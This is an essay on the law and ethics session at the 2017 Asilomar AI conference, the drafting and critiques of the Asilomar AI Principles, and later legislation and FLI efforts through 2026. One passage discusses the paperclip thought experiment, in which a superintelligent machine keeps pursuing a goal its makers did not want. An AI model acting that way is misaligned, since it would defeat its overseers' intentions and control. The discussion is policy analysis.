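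Safety raises a similar problem of definition. Politicians like to say that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers. They would have to decide whether to compare the cars with drivers who have the latest safety features, and whether the cars must be safer in all conditions or only on average. Somebody must then test the cars. On privacy, Calo expected AI to work out intimate facts from harmless ones, such as where a person eats lunch. The last area was work and taxation. A government that relies on income tax loses revenue when machines replace employees.

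Calo was also wary of the industry standards in which Scherer, his fellow panellist, had placed his hopes. Both saw that companies could drop a code without a penalty, but Calo added that codes can even be illegal. The American government sued the National Society of Professional Engineers in the 1970s over a code of ethics that restricted bidding, and again in the 1990s over its limits on advertising. A standard for emergency stops on robots seems much less likely to break competition law than a rule about bidding, but an industry that writes its own rules has to consider the risk. Calo did not oppose the effort altogether, and had served on the law committee for IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*.

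Calo disagreed most sharply with the conference's interest in superintelligence. He did not think AI threatened humanity's existence in the foreseeable future, and he saw nothing in the research of 2017 that pointed towards the full intelligence of even a lower mammal. He also doubted the story of a machine that destroys the world to make paperclips, because it would have to be too primitive to question a single arbitrary goal yet clever enough to outwit everybody. He worried more about a person or group using AI to attack society.

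The first of these arguments is out of date now that general-purpose models exist. The second depends on the assumption that a cleverer machine would also choose more sensible goals, which people who worry about superintelligence deny. A machine could understand that its makers did not want the paperclips and still have no reason to stop making them.

Calo's complaint about priorities is separate, and he had already made it with Kate Crawford of Microsoft, who also sat on the law panel. In a *Nature* article of October 2016, which Calo's essay cites, they wrote that fears about the future were "distracting researchers from the real risks of deployed systems". Calo takes from it the example of police forces, which use software to predict where crime will happen but do not routinely use it to predict which officers will use excessive force. Somebody has to study whom a system is used on as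 well as whether it works. American laws on hacking and digital locks can hinder this work by deterring outsiders from testing a company's software, according to a 2016 report that Crawford co-wrote.

Some others at the conference agreed, including Dan Weld, a computer scientist at Calo's university, who told FLI that talk of superhuman AI was a distraction from job losses and terrorism. But according to Slate Star Codex, one of the best-received talks had called for breaking the taboo on AI safety research. The blog also described the danger of an arms race. If two teams are equally close to superintelligence and the winner takes everything, both will be tempted to skip the safety tests. Attendees concluded that this called for regulation within countries and cooperation between them.

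Calo offers no figures to show that one concern draws money or attention from the other. FLI's grants are slight evidence that it doesn't have to, because the same programme funded both research on advanced AI and Roff's catalogue of weapons already in service.

### AI and ethics: whose values, and who decides

Kay Firth-Butterfield was vice-chair of the IEEE initiative behind *Ethically Aligned Design* and wanted to turn general principles into standards that engineers could apply. In the Future of Life Institute's *Kay Firth-Butterfield Interview*, she said she expected AI to bring profound change "even before it is 'advanced'", and thought political systems gave people little encouragement to plan that far ahead. She also feared that autonomous weapons would end up in domestic policing, which a convention on the conduct of war might not prevent.

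She also wanted people to control their own data, including the right to sell it, while encouraging them to share it for public health. Calo's essay suggests a difficulty with this, because if AI finds patterns that people cannot see, they cannot know what they give away when they agree to share something.

Francesca Rossi of IBM was most interested in value alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values. The Asilomar principle on value alignment covers "highly autonomous" systems. In *Francesca Rossi Interview* (Conn, 2017), Rossi extended it to systems that only advise, because a doctor who makes the final decision still has to know the software's goals. She considered this a present problem, whether or not superintelligence ever arrived. The doctor is in much the same position as the soldier in Roff and Moyes's briefing, who can press a button but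 may not understand the computer's recommendation.

Rossi proposed that people write down the values that matter for each job, and that researchers then work out how to build them into AI systems. Her FLI project tried to express ethical laws as constraints on what a system may do. Vincent Conitzer, another grant recipient, looked for patterns in the ethical decisions people make. A written constraint is easier to inspect and dispute, but its author has to think of it in advance. Learned patterns might cover more situations, but they might also reproduce people's prejudices.

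Lin saw a problem with either method: a system that aligns perfectly with any values will also serve bad ones, so somebody still has to choose the values. By December 2018 Rossi was giving this more weight. At an event recorded in the Carnegie Council's *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), she said that values and regulations differ around the world, that China had to be part of the conversation, and that people outside AI research had been the ones to raise the problem of bias. In the 2017 interview she had praised the conference's mix of disciplines but mostly stressed that AI researchers could treat ethics as a technical subject.

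Wendell Wallach came from machine ethics, an older and more philosophical field that studies how computers could take ethics into account when they act. He told the same event that most of the field's work concerned modest, near-term systems, although some of his colleagues wondered whether a machine could one day have rights and responsibilities. At the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, he had realised that AI researchers hardly knew this field, or the people who investigate major accidents and study how operators work with complex machines. He used his FLI grant to bring these groups together. They debated whether solving today's problems would help with superintelligence or whether superintelligence was a completely different kind of problem.

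In May 2017 Wallach listed superintelligence among seven big issues, alongside algorithmic bias, transparency, unemployment, cybersecurity, malicious use and autonomous weapons. He favoured "soft" governance for AI (industry standards, technical fixes and public consultation) because it can change faster than legislation. Soft governance may work for a company that needs its customers' trust, but it suits autonomous weapons poorly because armies do not have to follow industry standards.

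## How was the session connected to the Asilomar AI Principles?

The Asilomar AI Principles are soft governance in Wallach's sense, because nobody has to follow them. They cover several of the same subjects as the Sunday session, but no account of the drafting describes the session as part of it.

### How FLI drafted the principles

Before the conference, the organisers at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, made a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and tried to merge the overlapping ones into a set of principles. They then surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily in response. According to FLI, small breakout groups discussed the principles at Asilomar, and their comments produced several new ones, improvements to others and sometimes competing versions of the same one. FLI then surveyed all the attendees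 on every version. Each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of participants.

Much of the content therefore predates the conference. Lin told Conn that he signed because FLI had done "something like a meta-analysis" of earlier lists, such as those from Stanford, IEEE and the White House, rather than just adding another.

The breakout groups met on Friday and Saturday afternoon, so they had probably finished before Sunday's speakers began. But Scott Alexander, who writes Slate Star Codex, and the computer scientist Bart Selman, in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), both remember debating the principles at lunch. Neither gives a day, so it could have been Sunday's lunch, which came straight after the law session. FLI does not date the final survey either. If attendees answered it on Sunday, they had just heard the lawyers, but they were probably choosing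 between versions that the groups had settled by Saturday.

The speakers could also influence the text as individuals, since FLI surveyed everyone who attended. Francesca Rossi sat on the conference's scientific organising committee. CSER, which Rees and Price co-founded, reported that its researchers and advisers helped develop the principles. Romero, Rossi and Firth-Butterfield signed them, though a signature shows only support for the finished text.

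The clearest link is the wording of the second principle in the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which lists research questions that should be funded. One is how to make legal systems "more fair and efficient, to keep pace with AI", which is almost exactly the question on the programme for Sunday morning. The principle's questions about robustness and prosperity match the descriptions of Saturday morning's and Friday afternoon's sessions just as closely. FLI presumably wrote the programme and this principle from the same notes. The principle omits the treaties and algorithms in Sunday's question and adds managing the risks of AI.

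### What the principles leave to courts and legislatures

The failure transparency principle reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." A court would need to know who must be able to find out why, whether the manufacturer's engineers, an accident investigator or the injured person, and what happens if nobody can. A legislature could require a data recorder, give victims a right to see the evidence, or presume that a company without records is at fault. Each of these fits the principle, but they would cost companies very different amounts.

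Under the principle on judicial transparency, "any involvement by an autonomous system" in judicial decisions should come with a "satisfactory explanation" that a competent human authority can audit. A company could still argue that software which gives a judge a risk score is only advising and is not autonomous. Parole, the example in Alexander's post, might also fall outside the principle, because American parole boards are usually not courts. The principle doesn't mention the defendant, so an explanation might satisfy an auditor even if the defendant never sees it.

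The responsibility principle makes designers and builders "stakeholders in the moral implications" of how people use and misuse their systems and what the systems do. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher who attended, thought this was important. In *Joshua Greene Interview* (Conn, 2017), he described how engineers leave safety to managers, managers leave it to lawmakers, and lawmakers leave it to a commission full of people from the companies. Selman told Conn about a student who asked why a future Google employee should worry about ethics when the responsibility would be Google's. A speaker replied that the person who writes the code is often the only one who knows what is in it.

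That is a good reason for engineers to speak up, but it doesn't help a court decide who should pay. The principle covers moral responsibility and omits the companies that sell or operate a system. Scherer's 2016 article was much more definite. It proposed letting the victim of an uncertified system recover full damages from any of those companies.

A related principle holds that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". Greene found it unclear what would violate this, because people build the systems and so delegate everything in some sense. Lin saw a legal problem even where somebody has clearly delegated a decision. A driver who swerves by reflex into another car has had an accident, but if a self-driving car does the same, the collision may look like premeditated harm because its makers decided the response in advance.

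The remaining two principles are even more open to interpretation. The principle on the science-policy link calls for "constructive and healthy exchange" between AI researchers and policymakers. Blue and Hogan ask what makes an exchange healthy, and point out that conflict also has a role in making policy. The principle would cover both private lobbying meetings and public hearings.

The arms race principle reads: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." It does not call for the ban that Goose wanted, and it does not define the weapons. A government could claim to follow it by building so many that no other country tries to compete. Selman thought it was much harder to say whether countries could avoid a race than whether they should, and that the principle was mainly valuable for starting a discussion. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Future of Life Institute that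 the race had already begun, with "stupid AI" that could not tell combatants from civilians.

Greene defended the principles' vagueness, saying they had to be general enough for people to agree on and specific enough not to be empty. He added that they were not legally binding. Their purpose was to set expectations before anybody knew which company or country would get powerful AI first, since people readily agree to share benefits that nobody has yet. Greene recognised that whoever got it first might feel differently, which is a reason to have a firmer agreement in place by then.

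Scherer ended his talk on the same problem. On his last slide he wrote, "We cannot stop with general statements of principles", and urged the audience to engage "law, policy, and ethics people" rather than fear them. His own theory explains why principles alone were not enough for him. A jury can decide whether a robot had the logger that a written standard required, but not whether a company took part in a healthy exchange. Firth-Butterfield told the Future of Life Institute that her work on IEEE standards was one reason signing mattered to her.

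Lin identified an obstacle to this. Architects, doctors and lawyers must be trained and licensed, which lets their professions impose a code of ethics, but anyone who can write code is effectively a programmer. In a remark to Gizmodo quoted in Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*, he called the principles a "standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity". This is also a problem for Scherer, because a court that looks for an industry consensus has to decide who belongs to the industry.

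### Were they platitudes?

Alexander thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes", such as the idea that everybody should benefit from AI, and found it hilarious to watch a room full of geniuses debate them. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes while others became very emotional. His own table, moderated by a philosophy professor, reached an answer that seemed to him obviously correct in hindsight, but he wrote that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

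Selman, who was much more positive about the project, similarly remembered that most of the principles sounded good at once and that the groups modified a few. But people don't usually come close to blows over platitudes, so some of the drafts must have had more substance, or the participants read more into them.

The 90% threshold may explain what happened to those drafts, because a list that nearly everyone must agree on tends to be bland, however good the discussion. If all 157 people on FLI's lists answered the final survey, sixteen refusals would have put a version below the threshold. A call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, or for strict liability, would have needed support from almost everyone in a group that included executives, academics and campaigners. FLI has not listed the rejected versions, so nobody can check whether anyone proposed either.

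### Did the process favour industry?

Blue and Hogan object to the process as well as the text. They argue that the Asilomar model, in which invited experts meet and agree on rules for their own field, shuts out the public and strengthens the industry's control over regulation. They also think FLI used it to promote longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a priority now.

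Their strongest argument is historical. In 2000, many organisers of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA returned to Asilomar and concluded that their model no longer worked. They thought commercial interests had become too powerful, opinion was too polarised, and future meetings needed more than scientists. Paul Berg, who had led the 1975 effort, wrote in 2008 that it would "simply be too late" once corporate scientists dominated a field. AI in 2017 was much closer to that point than genetics had been in 1975. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was among the 2017 conference's sponsors.

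Blue and Hogan are less convincing about the programme. They infer from the session descriptions that much of the conference was about the permissibility of innovation, "ways to circumvent regulation" and the inevitability of superintelligence. They quote Sunday's question as an example, but it was about how to update legal systems and treaties, which is evidence against their reading. Goose came to Asilomar wanting a treaty, Calo had spent years arguing that governments needed their own experts, and Romero ran an organisation that regularly sues the government. Four of Sunday's seventeen speakers worked for companies or for OpenAI, compared with four of the eight on Saturday's panel about human-level AI. Scherer's enthusiasm for shaping policy without a government's approval supports their reading better than the session's title does.

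Blue and Hogan also say that nobody at the conference represented the perspective of groups that AI already harms. Yet Kate Crawford, whose work on AI's environmental damage they cite, was on the law panel. They list Meredith Whittaker among the critics who were conspicuously absent, but Conn's caption to the group photograph includes that name. They weaken their own case by overestimating the attendance and believing that all the talks are public, since the meeting was smaller and less open than they thought.

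The principles themselves give them better support. None of the 23 mentions bias or discrimination, although both were well known by January 2017 and Crawford and Calo had just written about them in *Nature*. Blue and Hogan also point out that the privacy principle covers the data people generate but not the data others collect about them. The list does address existing harms, though, since 13 of the principles are about ethics and values and only five are about longer-term issues.

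The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the rights groups and law professors, who spoke as experts rather than as members of the public. The public could comment on each principle after the conference, through FLI's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles*, but FLI had already published the list by then.

### From principles to legislation

The principles had over 1,500 signatures by the end of January 2017, according to CSER, and the total has since reached 5,720. A 2023 FLI letter drew over 31,000 signatures, and a 2025 letter drew over 106,000.

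California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018. Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August. The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) supports them as "guiding values" for AI and public policy. Such a resolution states an opinion and creates no legal duties. The Future of Life Institute celebrated the vote as historic, but its *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) concedes that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

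Legislators tried to repeat the endorsement in 2023 with a resolution that an analysis for the California State Assembly called "virtually identical". The Assembly adopted it 74 to 0. Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023) shows that it then went to the Senate's judiciary committee, and records no vote by the full Senate. AGORA's database entry *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) lists it as enacted on 30 November 2024, but the two-year session ended that day, so the resolution more likely expired.

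FLI itself was moving beyond voluntary principles by then. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. As Blue and Hogan describe, FLI quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and complained that this was not happening. FLI was using the principles as Greene had hoped, as an expectation to hold companies to, but it had no way to enforce them.

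In October 2025, FLI organised a statement that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The last of the Asilomar principles had allowed superintelligence as long as its developers served widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity. The 2025 statement instead called for prohibiting its development until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

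The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) later set out a new set of 33 principles. It keeps some of the Asilomar wording, but its failure transparency principle now covers "who is responsible" as well as why the harm happened. Developers would be liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and executives could face criminal penalties for catastrophic harm. The declaration also rules out legal personhood for AI and calls for independent oversight, "not industry self-regulation". Courts would still have to decide which safety controls are adequate, much as they decide what counts as reasonable care.

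The drafting was also broader. According to Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, a coalition that included trade unions, faith groups and conservative media figures wrote the declaration over several workshops. Whittaker endorsed it. The broader drafting partly addresses Blue and Hogan's complaint about who takes part, although organisations and prominent people still did the writing.

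In a February 2026 statement published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), Tegmark argued that people's safety and rights should not depend on the rules a company sets for itself, and called on lawmakers to act. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September there were bills to ban superintelligent AI in the United States and Britain. On 4 December, FLI published Hamza Chaudhry's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety tests before anyone uses or deploys the AI systems it covers, and would ban the most dangerous ones outright.
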